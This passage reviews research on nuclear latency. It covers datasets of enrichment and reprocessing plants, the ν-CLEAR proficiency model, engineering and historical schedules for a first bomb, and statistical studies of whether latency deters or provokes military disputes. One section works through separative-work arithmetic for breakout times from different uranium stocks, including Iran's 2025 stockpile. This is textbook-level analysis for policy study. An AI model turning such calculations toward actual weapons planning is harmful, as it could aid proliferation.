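Fuhrmann and Tkach raise a similar objection to a 2010 engineering study by Nelson and Sprecher, which counted only unarmed states able to make nuclear fuel in large production plants. Five states qualified: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. South Africa did not, although it had made the material for six bombs. Argentina's inclusion is also odd by the standards of version 1.2, which lists only laboratory and pilot plants there. Experts evidently disagree about what counts as a large plant, as well as whether size should matter.

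Including every laboratory causes the opposite problem. A laboratory that separated ten grams of plutonium a year would need 800 years to collect the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes for a first weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that some analysts might want to exclude Yugoslavia, which could produce only small amounts of plutonium, and they designed the dataset to allow this.

Yugoslavia's government seems to have thought its nuclear programme mattered. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a later book by Fuhrmann, begins with a warning from a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, in March 1977. Kukoč said that Yugoslavia would acquire nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it did so depended least of all on Yugoslavia. Researchers estimating how soon states could build a bomb would have good reason to leave Yugoslavia out, but doing so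 would remove a clear example from a study of how governments use their nuclear programmes as a threat.

Researchers can keep the groups apart instead of choosing one threshold. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark did this in *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022), a study of American diplomacy. They found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly acknowledged laboratory plants, and fewer to countries that tried to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret. A single code for "has a plant" would have combined these countries, and the two patterns might have cancelled out.

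### The 2024 update

*Influence without arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) has a chapter on identifying latent nuclear powers. The book uses an updated database, which Fuhrmann (2024) said in a talk covers about 250 sites in 33 countries. The database came out of a collaboration with nuclear engineers at Texas A&M University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that shared its unclassified data.

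Fuhrmann said it was impossible to be certain that the list was complete. The team had shown it to experts and asked what was missing. They also compared it with a declassified CIA document from the 1970s that described the enrichment and reprocessing capabilities then known around the world. Fuhrmann is more confident about the earlier decades, for which more such documents are available.

The book also divides latency into two levels. According to a review by Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, a country has *partial latency* if it can produce gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, and *full latency* if it can produce enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen countries got no further than partial latency, ten reached full latency without building weapons, and ten built weapons.

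This division is more useful than the three size categories for judging how close a state is to a bomb, because it depends on what the state can produce. A country with a productive pilot plant can have full latency, whereas requiring a commercial plant would exclude cases like Israel and North Korea before they armed. The division is probably harder to code, though. Sources often report whether a plant is a laboratory or a factory, but estimating whether it could produce enough material for a bomb takes technical information that governments may keep secret. "Enough for at least one bomb" also does not specify how long production would take.

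The division changes one of the dataset's best-known results. Fuhrmann and Tkach concluded in 2015 that latency was three times as common as nuclear weapons, because 31 countries had built plants and 10 had built bombs. If latency requires the ability to make enough material for a bomb, the total falls to 20 countries. Latency is then only twice as common as nuclear weapons, and half of the countries that reached it went on to build them.

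Published totals also differ for less important reasons. Whitlark and Mehta, who require an operational plant, count 32 states, while Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 and Fuhrmann later counts 33. Disagreements over borderline countries therefore change the total by one or two, while excluding countries with only partial latency reduces it by 13.

The updated database still ends in 2012, and version 1.2 appears to be the latest public version of the plant list. To study later years, researchers have to extend the list from other sources. For reprocessing, one starting point is the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Facilities*, which lists the plants known as of 2024. It includes plants that are temporarily shut down or at an advanced stage of construction, so a researcher would have to check when each one operated before using it to code a country-year.

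## How can a yes-or-no code become a degree or a time?

A yes-or-no code for operating an enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant gives a 1 to every state that runs one, however quickly that state could make enough material for a bomb. Suppose two states each run a plant with about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges. The first has only natural uranium to feed into it and would need more than a year to make enough material. The second has uranium that it has already enriched to 60 percent and would need less than a week.

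Researchers have tried to improve on the yes-or-no code in two ways. Some political scientists estimate the degree of a state's nuclear capability on a continuous scale. Engineers have mostly tried to estimate how much time a state would need to build a weapon.

### Estimating a degree

Jo and Gartzke's score from 0 to 7 already measures degree, but crudely. Adding up indicators assumes that each is equally informative and that every entry is correct. Smith and Spaniel's *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2018) replaces the sum with a *latent variable model*, which uses several imperfect indicators to estimate an unobserved quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate. They call this quantity *nuclear proficiency*.

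The dataset covers 8,086 country-years and has 16 yes-or-no indicators. Seven match the components of Jo and Gartzke's index, such as electricity and nitric acid. Four more record enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water reactors and other reactors. The last five record whether a state has explored, pursued, possessed or tested nuclear weapons, and whether it has submarines (presumably nuclear-powered).

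The model comes from item-response theory, a set of methods widely used to score exams. *An alternative statistical framework for measuring proficiency* (Luby, 2023) applies it to fingerprint examiners. An examiner's percentage of correct answers depends partly on how hard the comparisons were, and item-response theory accounts for that difficulty. In ν-CLEAR, states take the place of examiners and indicators the place of comparisons.

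The standard formula for the chance that state *i* shows indicator *j* is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ (theta) is the state's proficiency. The indicator's *difficulty*, *b*, is the proficiency at which a state has a 50 percent chance of showing it. Its *discrimination*, *a*, determines how sharply that chance rises as proficiency increases. An indicator with low discrimination is noisy, because less proficient states often show it and more proficient states often lack it.

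In an invented example, state D has a car and radio industry but no enrichment plant, and state E has an enrichment plant but no car and radio industry. A simple count gives each of them 1 out of 2. Suppose the car and radio industry has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, while the enrichment plant has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. For a state with a proficiency of 2, the chance of having an enrichment plant is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88 percent. The other chances follow in the same way:

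| Proficiency | Chance of a car and radio industry | Chance of an enrichment plant | Chance of D's record (cars only) | Chance of E's record (enrichment only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 44% | 6% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 9% | 24% |

Each entry in the last two columns is the chance of having one indicator multiplied by the chance of lacking the other. If the three levels were equally likely before anyone looked at the codes, D would have a 53 percent chance of being at level 0, 37 percent at level 1 and 10 percent at level 2. For E, the chances would be 12, 39 and 49 percent. E is therefore probably more proficient than D, although their counts are equal.

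E ranks above D because the enrichment plant has the higher discrimination. When every state has a code for every indicator, this formula ranks states by the total discrimination of the indicators they have, so if the two discriminations had been equal, D and E would have received the same estimate, however much harder an enrichment plant is to build. Difficulty affects the ranking only when some codes are missing, just as it matters when comparing examiners who judged different fingerprints.

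### What the estimates measure

In a real application, the model estimates *a* and *b*, which are not chosen by hand, together with the states' proficiency from the pattern of codes. An indicator gets a high discrimination if the states that have it also tend to have most of the other indicators.

Alyssa Martinec, in a slide presentation on Smith and Spaniel's paper, reports that weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants are relatively noisy indicators of nuclear ability. Power plants are noisy because a government can buy one from a foreign supplier. Exploring weapons also takes little ability, and Romania and Libya both had weapons programmes that made no real progress.

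The result for reprocessing is more surprising, because separating plutonium is one of the two main routes to a bomb. One possible reason is that many reprocessing plants were small laboratories, like Argentina's first plant at Ezeiza. If so, studies that enter a 1 for any ENR plant combine a fairly good indicator, enrichment, with a poor one, reprocessing. But "noisy" here means only that an indicator doesn't fit the pattern of the other fifteen. Five of the sixteen indicators describe general industry, so the scale may partly reflect how industrialised a country is. Reprocessing could therefore look noisy and still be good evidence of how soon a state could build a bomb.

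The five indicators about weapons and submarines cause a different problem. A "no" on any of them counts as evidence of low proficiency, but some states, such as Japan, could test a weapon and choose not to. These indicators suit a measure of everything a state has shown it can do, but they fit latency less well, because latency concerns what an unarmed state could do if it decided to arm. They could also make some findings circular. A researcher who used the scores to predict which states pursue weapons would be using pursuit to predict itself, unless they first re-estimated the model without the pursuit indicator.

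Martinec also points out that the model does not explicitly allow for change over time or for dependence between activities. Multiplying the two chances in the example above assumes that, among equally proficient states, having one indicator makes the other neither more nor less likely. But acid production appears in two of Jo and Gartzke's rules. If ν-CLEAR follows those rules, as its column names suggest, a single missing acid figure for North Korea would count as two independent signs of weakness, and the model would overstate the probability that North Korea was weak.

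### Using uncertain scores in a regression

Unlike a count, a latent variable model produces a range of plausible values for each country-year. In the invented example, E has a 64 percent chance of being more proficient than D, a 26 percent chance of being at the same level, and a 10 percent chance of being less proficient.

A regression that used only the best estimate for each state would leave out that last possibility. Its results would usually look more certain than they should, and random errors in the scores would tend to pull the estimated effect of proficiency towards zero. One standard remedy is to draw a plausible value for every country-year, run the regression, and repeat this many times with new draws. D would rank above E in about a tenth of the draws. The researcher then combines the results, and variation between them widens the final margin of error.

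Smith and Spaniel revisited existing results with their estimates to show how researchers can account for measurement error. The copy of the data packaged for the programming language R contains the 16 indicators but no estimated scores, so anyone using it to do the same would have to fit the model themselves.

ν-CLEAR improves on a count because it weights the evidence and reports uncertainty. But its scale has no natural unit. If a state moves from 1 to 2, nobody can tell from the score whether it has come a month or five years closer to a bomb.

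### Engineering schedules

Albert Wohlstetter's team, which in 1977 counted nine states with full access to fissile material, also estimated how long each group of states would need for a first bomb. Sagan sets out the figures:

- The nine states, which included Japan, West Germany and Canada, would need one year. They would have to turn the material into metal, design a weapon, build it and test it, and the team assumed they could work on all four steps in parallel.
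- Fifteen states with a reactor, but no fissile material except in its fuel, would need four years to build a reprocessing plant and finish a weapon.
- All other states would need at least six years, because they would have to build a reactor as well.

The team called these figures rough approximations, based on American experience. Sagan finds the six-year estimate especially low, because it assumes that a government would agree on the project and that other countries would not obstruct it. The four-year estimate has a gap in its logic, since a state cannot make plutonium metal before its reprocessing plant is working. The starting points were also a problem. The team put Israel in the four-year group, but by most accounts it already had nuclear weapons in 1977.

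*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats the bomb as an industrial project. It lists 196 tasks and records which must come before which. The *critical path*, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, sets the earliest date the project can finish. Tasks off that path have some slack. For instance, a delay of up to 24 weeks in obtaining one type of crucible would not delay the weapon.

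Their imaginary government works in secret with a budget of $190 million and wants a first batch of six simple uranium weapons. The model gives these times:

| Starting point | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate, normal resources | 338 |
| Uranium ore concentrate, all resources doubled | 260 |
| Uranium hexafluoride and a prototype centrifuge process | 216 |
| 300 kilograms of stolen highly enriched uranium | 208 |

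Doubling the money, labour and materials saves less than a quarter of the time, because every task has a minimum duration that extra resources cannot shorten. In the last row, a government that stole all the highly enriched uranium it needed would still take four years to finish its six weapons, although analysts often treat fissile material as the main obstacle.

Four years is hard to reconcile with other estimates of the same stage. Wohlstetter's team allowed one year from fissile material to a bomb, and American officials have put the figure for Iran at between several months and a year. Part of the difference arises because Harney and colleagues' schedule ends with a batch of six weapons. Another reason, according to Sagan, is that it follows careful American peacetime practice, allowing, for example, 40 weeks to finalise the design and 24 weeks to build a mock-up to check that the weapon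 fits its delivery vehicle. A government in a hurry could cut such steps or do much of the work in secret beforehand. But the schedule also assumes a well-run organisation, which many governments would not have. Sagan thinks it is difficult to know which bias is stronger.

### Historical averages

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory avoided relying on American experience by collecting the records of many countries' programmes, including failed ones. These are some of the averages from its 2005 study, as Sagan reproduces them:

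| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average years to a pilot plant | Average years to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 6 | 5 | not given | 6 |
| Gas centrifuges | 18 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Electromagnetic separation | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Aerodynamic separation | 3 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Success meant producing more than a few grams of material. Another 14 countries were interested in laser enrichment, and none of them succeeded.

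These times are much longer than the engineers' estimates. Reprocessing took ten years on average, while Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for the plant and the bomb together. The gap is larger for aerodynamic separation, which enriches uranium by forcing a gas containing it round tight curves at high speed. The 338-week project in Harney and colleagues' model used this method and took six and a half years for the whole job. The one country that succeeded with the method took 18 years to reach production.

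An engineering schedule gives the earliest date a well-managed project could finish, while a historical average includes programmes that ran short of money or were never urgent. The schedule is the safer guide to how much warning other governments would have, and the average is better for guessing what a typical programme would do.

The averages are also biased because they leave out countries that never reached production. Electromagnetic separation has the shortest average time for enriching uranium, at three years, but only one of the eleven interested countries succeeded with it. The 14-year average for centrifuges covers seven countries and leaves out the other eleven. Sagan adds that the averages combine advanced industrial states with poorer ones, and early programmes with later ones that faced stricter export controls. The laboratory's researchers thought their figures could represent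 current efforts, but Sagan advises more caution.

### Simulating a range of times

A single number of years doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Sweeney's *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), a dissertation at Texas A&M University, instead simulates a state's path to a weapon with tasks whose durations vary at random. The simulation produces a distribution of completion times, and "latency" is the expected time. A state with low latency in this sense is close to a bomb, whereas in most political science low latency means a state is far from one.

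Sweeney checked the method against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. The Pakistani case suggested that A. Q. Khan had changed the country's route to a bomb but might have saved it very little time. In a study of South Korea, Sweeney found that a commercial enrichment plant would shorten the expected time to a bomb more than either of two kinds of reprocessing, a kind of comparison that can't be made from a list of plants.

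The simulation assumes that the government has decided to build a weapon and that the analyst knows the possible routes and can estimate how long each activity takes. Its developers also wanted it to reflect politics. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, the project page of NSSPI, the Texas A&M nuclear security institute behind the work, describes including a state's motivations and willingness to spend in the time estimate. Sweeney tested an optional function that chooses a route according to what the government is likely to value. It might make some estimates more accurate, but it needed many more assumptions. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because a long estimated time could mean either that a state lacks the means or that its government is not strongly motivated.

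### Calculating breakout time

Estimating the time to produce fissile material is easier than estimating the time to a finished weapon, because it depends mainly on physics and on a few measurable quantities. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). The textbook formula is:

separative work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, leftover uranium and feed. Each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

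Take the state with 60 percent uranium. The IAEA's yardstick, as Fortune (2025) reported it, is that about 42 kilograms of such uranium is enough for one bomb if the state enriches it further to 90 percent. Suppose the state wants 25 kilograms of product at 90 percent. That leaves 17 kilograms of leftover uranium, which must contain the remaining uranium-235 and so is still enriched to about 16 percent. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 1.137 for the leftovers and 0.081 for the feed, so the work required is:

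25 × 1.758 + 17 × 1.137 − 42 × 0.081 ≈ 60 SWU

The time depends on the centrifuges. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the early machines behind the European company Urenco produced 1 SWU a year or less. At an assumed 0.8 SWU each, 5,000 centrifuges produce 4,000 SWU a year. The table applies the same formula to two other starting materials:

| Feed | Kilograms needed | Share of uranium-235 left in the waste | Separative work | Time with 5,000 centrifuges |
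|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,456 | 0.3% | 4,823 SWU | 14.5 months |
| Uranium at 5% | 556 | 1% | 962 SWU | 2.9 months |
| Uranium at 60% | 42 | 16% | 60 SWU | 5.5 days |

Starting from natural uranium, the work comes to 193 SWU per kilogram of product, close to the 200 that Harney and colleagues use. Starting from 60 percent takes about one-eightieth of the work. Better centrifuges shorten both times without changing that ratio. If each machine produced a full 1 SWU a year, the times would fall to about 11.6 months from natural uranium and 4.4 days from 60 percent. By 2004 Urenco's best centrifuges were approaching 100 SWU a year, and about 40 machines of that quality could do the work of all 5,000 older ones. A dataset that counted centrifuges without recording their type would not show this difference.

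These are minimum times for a plant that runs without losses. They leave out the time to rearrange the centrifuges and feed in the new material, which could easily matter when the enrichment itself takes only five days.

They also leave out *weaponisation*, the work of turning the material into a working bomb. Suppose that took a year and began only once the material was ready. The state with natural uranium would then have a bomb after about 26 months and the state with 60 percent uranium after about 12. The ratio between their times would fall from eighty to one for fissile material to roughly two to one for a weapon. If both states did most of the weaponisation work in advance, the ratio would rise again.

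### Stocks as opposed to plants

The two states in the calculation have the same plant and differ only in their stocks. The Nuclear Latency dataset records plants, so nothing in it distinguishes them.

Iran shows how much this can matter. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began. By the 42-kilogram measure, that was enough for about ten bombs. Iran also had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three established enrichment plants. Israeli and American strikes that month badly damaged all three plants.

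A coder who looked only at operating plants might give Iran a 1 for the first half of 2025 and a 0 for 2026, even though the strikes did not necessarily destroy the uranium. A state that still has such a stock needs only a small plant to finish enriching it. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 300 centrifuges, less than 2 percent of the number Iran had before the attacks, could in principle do the remaining 60 SWU of work in three months.

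Nobody outside Iran can do this calculation with confidence now, because inspectors have lost track of both the enriched uranium and the centrifuges. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), states that the agency cannot give the uranium's current size, composition or whereabouts. The agency also has no current figure for centrifuges, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make their parts. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the 2025 attacks. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

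The best entry for Iran in 2026 would therefore be a range and the date when inspectors last verified the stock. A single 0 or 1 would hide how little outsiders know, which is the most important fact about the case.

South Africa had the opposite mismatch between stocks and plants. It closed its enrichment plants in the 1990s, so a rule based on operating plants would score it 0 for 2002, when it still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It would have needed little or no enrichment to build a bomb. The obstacles were IAEA safeguards, the remaining work on a weapon, and its own decision to disarm.

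Stocks are harder to code than plants because they can move by truck and change from one month to the next, whereas a plant stays in one place for years and often appears in trade journals. The IAEA's figures for Iran were unusually detailed because the agency had inspectors there. Researchers could not easily reconstruct similar figures for, say, Argentina in 1990, when its enrichment plant was operating without IAEA safeguards.

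### Is any single measure possible?

Sagan concludes that any general measure of nuclear latency is "likely to be a chimera", because states that start from the same level of technology would still take different lengths of time to build a bomb. One reason is that they organise their programmes differently. In Romania, the dictator put his wife in charge of the nuclear programme, and she hired scientists according to whether they would promote her for a Nobel Prize. Jacques Hymans argues that such highly personal regimes tend to be slow and to fail more often. But North Korea has a similar kind of regime and built the bomb, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had been much closer to one than the CIA had thought. A measure that marked down personal dictatorships would have got both cases wrong.

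The time a country needs to build a bomb also depends on how urgently its government wants one. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, kept the country's weapons programme short of money partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. An estimate based on Egypt's reactors and scientists could not have accounted for that rivalry.

The answer also depends on what the state is trying to build. Outside observers often estimate that Japan could have a nuclear weapon within six months to a year. An internal Japanese study reportedly estimated three to five years. Both estimates could be right, because the study included an expanded reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile, which Japan would want in order to counter North Korea.

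ν-CLEAR appeared eight years after Sagan's chapter and is a serious attempt at a general measure. It answers Sagan's complaint that researchers had relied on weak proxies without asking how informative they were. It also includes enrichment and reprocessing, and like the industrial indexes it can serve as a control variable.

But the score does not measure speed, which was Sagan's concern. It omits the amount of enriched uranium a state holds, for example, so the two states with 5,000 centrifuges could receive identical scores. To convert scores into times, a researcher would need evidence that states with higher scores went on to build weapons faster. The researcher would have to use scores from before each state decided to build them and leave out the indicators that record weapons activity. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, at very different levels of urgency, and ten cases are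 probably too few to show a stable relationship.

The objection is weaker against a measure that states its conditions. "How long would Japan take?" has no single answer, but it has a fairly definite one if the question specifies producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from Japan's present stock, using its declared plants at full capacity. The 2015 Iran deal used a figure of this kind. Sagan also asks researchers to state both the starting point and the end point of any timeline. Such estimates are less convenient than a single ranking, because a researcher who wants to study attacks has to decide which estimate would have worried a rival government.

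## Does latency deter attack or provoke it?

Statistical studies disagree about whether latent states face fewer military disputes than other states, but most find that latent states start more disputes. Later work suggests that latency's effect on rivals depends on whether the latent state seems to be racing for a bomb.

### The first large test

When Fuhrmann and Tkach introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset in 2015, they used it to test whether latency deters attack or provokes it. They added latency to a model that Gartzke and Jo had built in 2009 to study the effects of nuclear weapons. The unit of analysis was the directed dyad-year, from 1945 to 2000, and the outcome was whether the challenger started a militarized dispute.

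The model was a *probit* regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It adds up a score for each row from characteristics such as distance, rivalry and regime type, then converts the score into a probability:

P(dispute) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × latent target + b₂ × latent challenger + other characteristics)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A negative b₁ would support deterrence, and a positive one would support provocation.

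Fuhrmann and Tkach found that, with other variables held at their averages, a target state with nuclear latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute than one without it. The effect was statistically significant and held when they accounted for which states had active weapons programmes.

Latent states at first appeared 77 percent more likely than others to start a dispute, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once weapons programmes were added to the model. States pursuing the bomb started more disputes, which seems to explain much of the apparent aggressiveness of latent states.

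The 40 percent figure needs some care, because it describes an average pair of states, and an average pair almost never fights. The same b₁ produces a smaller percentage reduction for a pair that is already close to conflict. Suppose b₁ is −0.13:

| Invented pair | Score without latency | Chance of a dispute | Chance if the target is latent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, indifferent states | −3.6 | 0.0159% | 0.0096% | 40% |
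| Hostile neighbours | −1.5 | 6.7% | 5.2% | 23% |

In this example, latency removes about a quarter of the risk for the hostile neighbours, which matter most to anyone worried about war. The absolute reduction is still much larger for them, at 1.5 percentage points a year.

Fuhrmann and Tkach called their analysis preliminary. They had found a correlation, and they left open whether latency caused the lower risk.

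### Conflicting results on deterrence

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found no significant link between latency and being targeted in violent disputes. Latent states were more likely to start disputes and to face American sanctions. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". If latency brings so little security or influence, they argued, critics had less reason to fear that the 2015 nuclear deal would strengthen Iran by leaving it with enrichment plants.

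William Spaniel, one of the creators of ν-CLEAR, sided with Fuhrmann and Tkach in 2019, reporting that latent states were less likely to become targets. In 2023 Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom found no such effect. A 2024 article on personalist regimes, which are dictatorships with few checks on the leader, found it again. These are the main results for which the designs are easiest to compare:

| Study | Data | Latent states as targets | Latent states as challengers |
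|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015 | Directed dyad-years, 1945–2000 | Nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute | 77% more likely to start one, but not significantly so after accounting for weapons programmes |
| Mehta and Whitlark, 2017 | Violent disputes | No significant difference | More likely to start disputes |
| Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, 2023 | Country-years, 1939–2004 | No significant difference | More likely to start disputes |
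| Article on personalist regimes, 2024 | Directed dyad-years, 1945–2000 | Less likely to face a dispute | About 40% more likely to start one |

The 2015 and 2024 studies cover the same years, use the same list of plants and share many control variables, so they do not independently confirm deterrence. But the 2024 article added a harder test, in which the deterrent effect remained significant. The test used *fixed effects*, which compare each pair of states with itself at different times. This rules out explanations based on permanent features of a pair, such as geography.

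Comparing pairs of states can also account for outside threats better than the country-year design of the 2023 study. States in dangerous regions have more enemies and more reason to build enrichment plants. If a study doesn't fully adjust for those enemies, the extra danger could hide a real deterrent effect. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom adjusted for whether a state had a rival with latency or nuclear weapons, but data with one row per country per year cannot include the country's distance from, and relations with, each possible attacker.

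That makes the evidence for some deterrence slightly stronger than a simple count of studies suggests, but it is still weak. A null result on violent disputes is hard to interpret because violent disputes are rarer than disputes in general, so the estimates are less precise. The studies also measure latency and disputes differently, which may partly explain why their findings conflict.

### Why latent states might start more disputes

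The usual explanation is emboldenment. A government that believes its nuclear programme will deter retaliation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This requires only that leaders believe in latent deterrence, even if they are wrong, so Mehta and Whitlark's two findings are compatible.

Many leaders seem to believe that the capacity to build a bomb gives them leverage. Fuhrmann examined ten countries and found officials who held this view. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 described nuclear latency as increasing the country's political and economic bargaining power. Spanish officials reportedly saw their facilities as a strong deterrent against countries in North Africa.

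Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom expected latency to embolden hawkish leaders most. They measured hawkishness with estimates from a latent variable model that combines evidence about leaders' psychology, experience and politics. Hawks were more likely than doves to start disputes in states without latency, but the difference was not significant in states with it. Latency was associated with more disputes under both kinds of leader.

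The paper suggests that other states may be especially careful around a hawk with a nuclear programme, leaving fewer occasions for a fight. Latency might also give doves a confidence that hawks already had. Both explanations came after the result, which contradicted the original hypothesis. The estimates for latent states were also very uncertain, so the analysis could have missed a real difference between hawks and doves.

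The 2024 article instead looked at whether anyone could restrain the leader. It scored regimes from 0 to 1 using eight yes-or-no questions about the leader's personal power. Latency increased the risk of starting a dispute only in states that scored above about 0.66, and even there the result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Personalist regimes were also more likely to pursue latency, with a predicted probability of 9.9 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for other regimes.

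This result could reconcile some of the earlier ones. Dovish and hawkish leaders may behave similarly if they have to answer to a cabinet, while a dictator can act on any confidence he gains from latency. But only 31 countries had built plants by 2012, and fewer were personalist dictatorships. One or two aggressive governments, such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq, could account for much of the pattern.

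The effect is also modest. For a typical pair of states, latency raised the challenger's predicted chance of starting a dispute in a given year from about one in 6,700 to one in 4,800.

### How could an unbuilt weapon deter?

The early statistical studies gave little explanation of why latency would deter anyone. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann complains that two of them, including his own with Tkach, each spent fewer than 500 words on the question. He sets out three mechanisms.

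The first is *deterrence by proliferation*, in which a state threatens to build nuclear weapons, but not necessarily to use them. In 1961 President Nasser said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. He implicitly promised that Egypt would hold back if Israel did.

In *deterrence by delayed attack*, a state threatens to build a bomb after fighting starts and then use it. For example, a long war with China or North Korea might give Japan time to do so.

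*Deterrence by doubt* works when rivals cannot be sure that a state is still unarmed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a nuclear device. Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. The case shows that doubt can worry an attacker without deterring it, since the American-led coalition still attacked and liberated Kuwait in February.

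All three mechanisms run into the problem of delay. A challenger may not think far enough ahead to see the danger, may expect to win before the bomb is ready, or may care less about a punishment that is years away. The last two effects fit into a simple condition. An attack is not worthwhile if:

p × C / (1 + r)^t > B

An attack is worthwhile if its expected benefit to the attacker exceeds the expected harm from later punishment, discounted for the delay. In an invented case, the benefit is 20, the punishment would do 100 in harm, and the attacker discounts the future at 20 percent a year. If the target needs one year to build a bomb and has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the discounted expected harm is about 42, and the attack isn't worthwhile. If the target needs five years, the attacker has longer to stop it, so suppose the chance of success falls to 30 percent. The discounted expected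 harm is then only about 12, and the attack is worthwhile.

A second problem is that carrying out the threat would also hurt the latent state. Building weapons is expensive and can bring sanctions, and using one would hurt the state far more. The third is that a state trying to deter its rivals may frighten them into attacking first or building weapons of their own.

Fuhrmann proposes three conditions that reduce these problems:

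- The state has an ENR plant that its rivals know about. This shortens the delay and forces rivals to think about the possibility of a bomb.
- The stakes are high for the latent state, so that its threat is believable.
- Its nuclear programme is restrained, meaning that the state is not racing to build a weapon.

The first condition depends on more than how quickly a country could build a bomb. Fuhrmann judges that Belgium could have built one about as quickly as Argentina in the early 1980s, but only Argentina worried other governments, because it was actively working on fissile material. A variable that records only operating plants scores Argentina 0 in those years, so it would miss the activity that Fuhrmann thinks made the difference.

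The second condition implies that latency should do more to prevent serious conflicts than minor incidents. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody had reason to think Japan would build a bomb in response. But the statistical results are roughly the reverse of what the theory predicts. Fuhrmann and Tkach found deterrence when they counted disputes of every kind, while Mehta and Whitlark found none when they looked at violent ones.

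Restraint preserves deterrence by proliferation, because a threat to build nuclear weapons won't deter a rival who expects the state to build them anyway. It also gives rivals less reason to attack early. But the more convincingly a state shows that it has no bomb, the less it can benefit from rivals' doubt about whether it has one.

Older critics thought these problems were fatal. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that in a crisis, states without assembled weapons would race to rearm before their rivals. He was responding to proposals to replace all existing arsenals with the capacity to rebuild them. Fuhrmann asks the narrower question of whether an unarmed state is better off with latency than without it.

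Even here, Fuhrmann cautiously predicts that the benefits may be small and inconsistent. That seems realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a study that found no average effect could still be compatible with it.

### Comparing rivals before and after

In his later statistical work, *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) follows states as they become latent, which improves on only comparing latent states with others. He examines four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, the similarity of rivals' foreign policies, and the number of American troops on a state's territory.

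The clearest published numbers are for foreign policy. Fuhrmann used votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the preferences were within pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. For each pair in which a state became latent, he used *matching and weighting* to find similar comparison pairs and give the closest ones more influence. He then used *difference-in-differences* to compare how much the two groups changed.

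With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in which one rival became latent | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Matched pairs in which neither did | 41 | 43 | +2 |

The matched pairs suggest that similarity would have risen by 2 points anyway. The estimated effect of latency is the remaining 4 points, or 10 percent of the starting score.

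In the real data, the result depended on whether the newly latent state's nuclear programme was restrained. After a state with a restrained programme became latent, the rivals' foreign policies moved 8 to 12 percent closer, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, their policies moved 10 to 32 percent further apart. Studies that put both kinds of state in a single "latent" category would average these two effects, which is another possible reason for the mixed results of earlier work.

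The design handles permanent differences between pairs well. Its main assumption is that, without latency, the pair would have followed the same path as its matches. That assumption could fail if, say, a new government both opened an enrichment plant and set out to improve relations with its neighbours.

The assumption is most doubtful for states racing to build a bomb. Governments usually start such programmes because they expect serious trouble with a rival, so relations might have worsened even if the plant had never opened. Matching can correct for this only if the coming trouble had already affected the characteristics used to choose the matches.

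The closer votes are also hard to interpret, because a similarity score does not show which of the two rivals moved. If the rival moved toward the latent state's position, that would suggest influence, but the latent state may instead have softened its own position to reassure others, which would look more like a drawback of becoming latent.

Fuhrmann reports that states that combine ENR plants with restraint also experience fewer international crises, and that their rivals are less likely to build nuclear weapons. States that race for a bomb get less reliable deterrence and face arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

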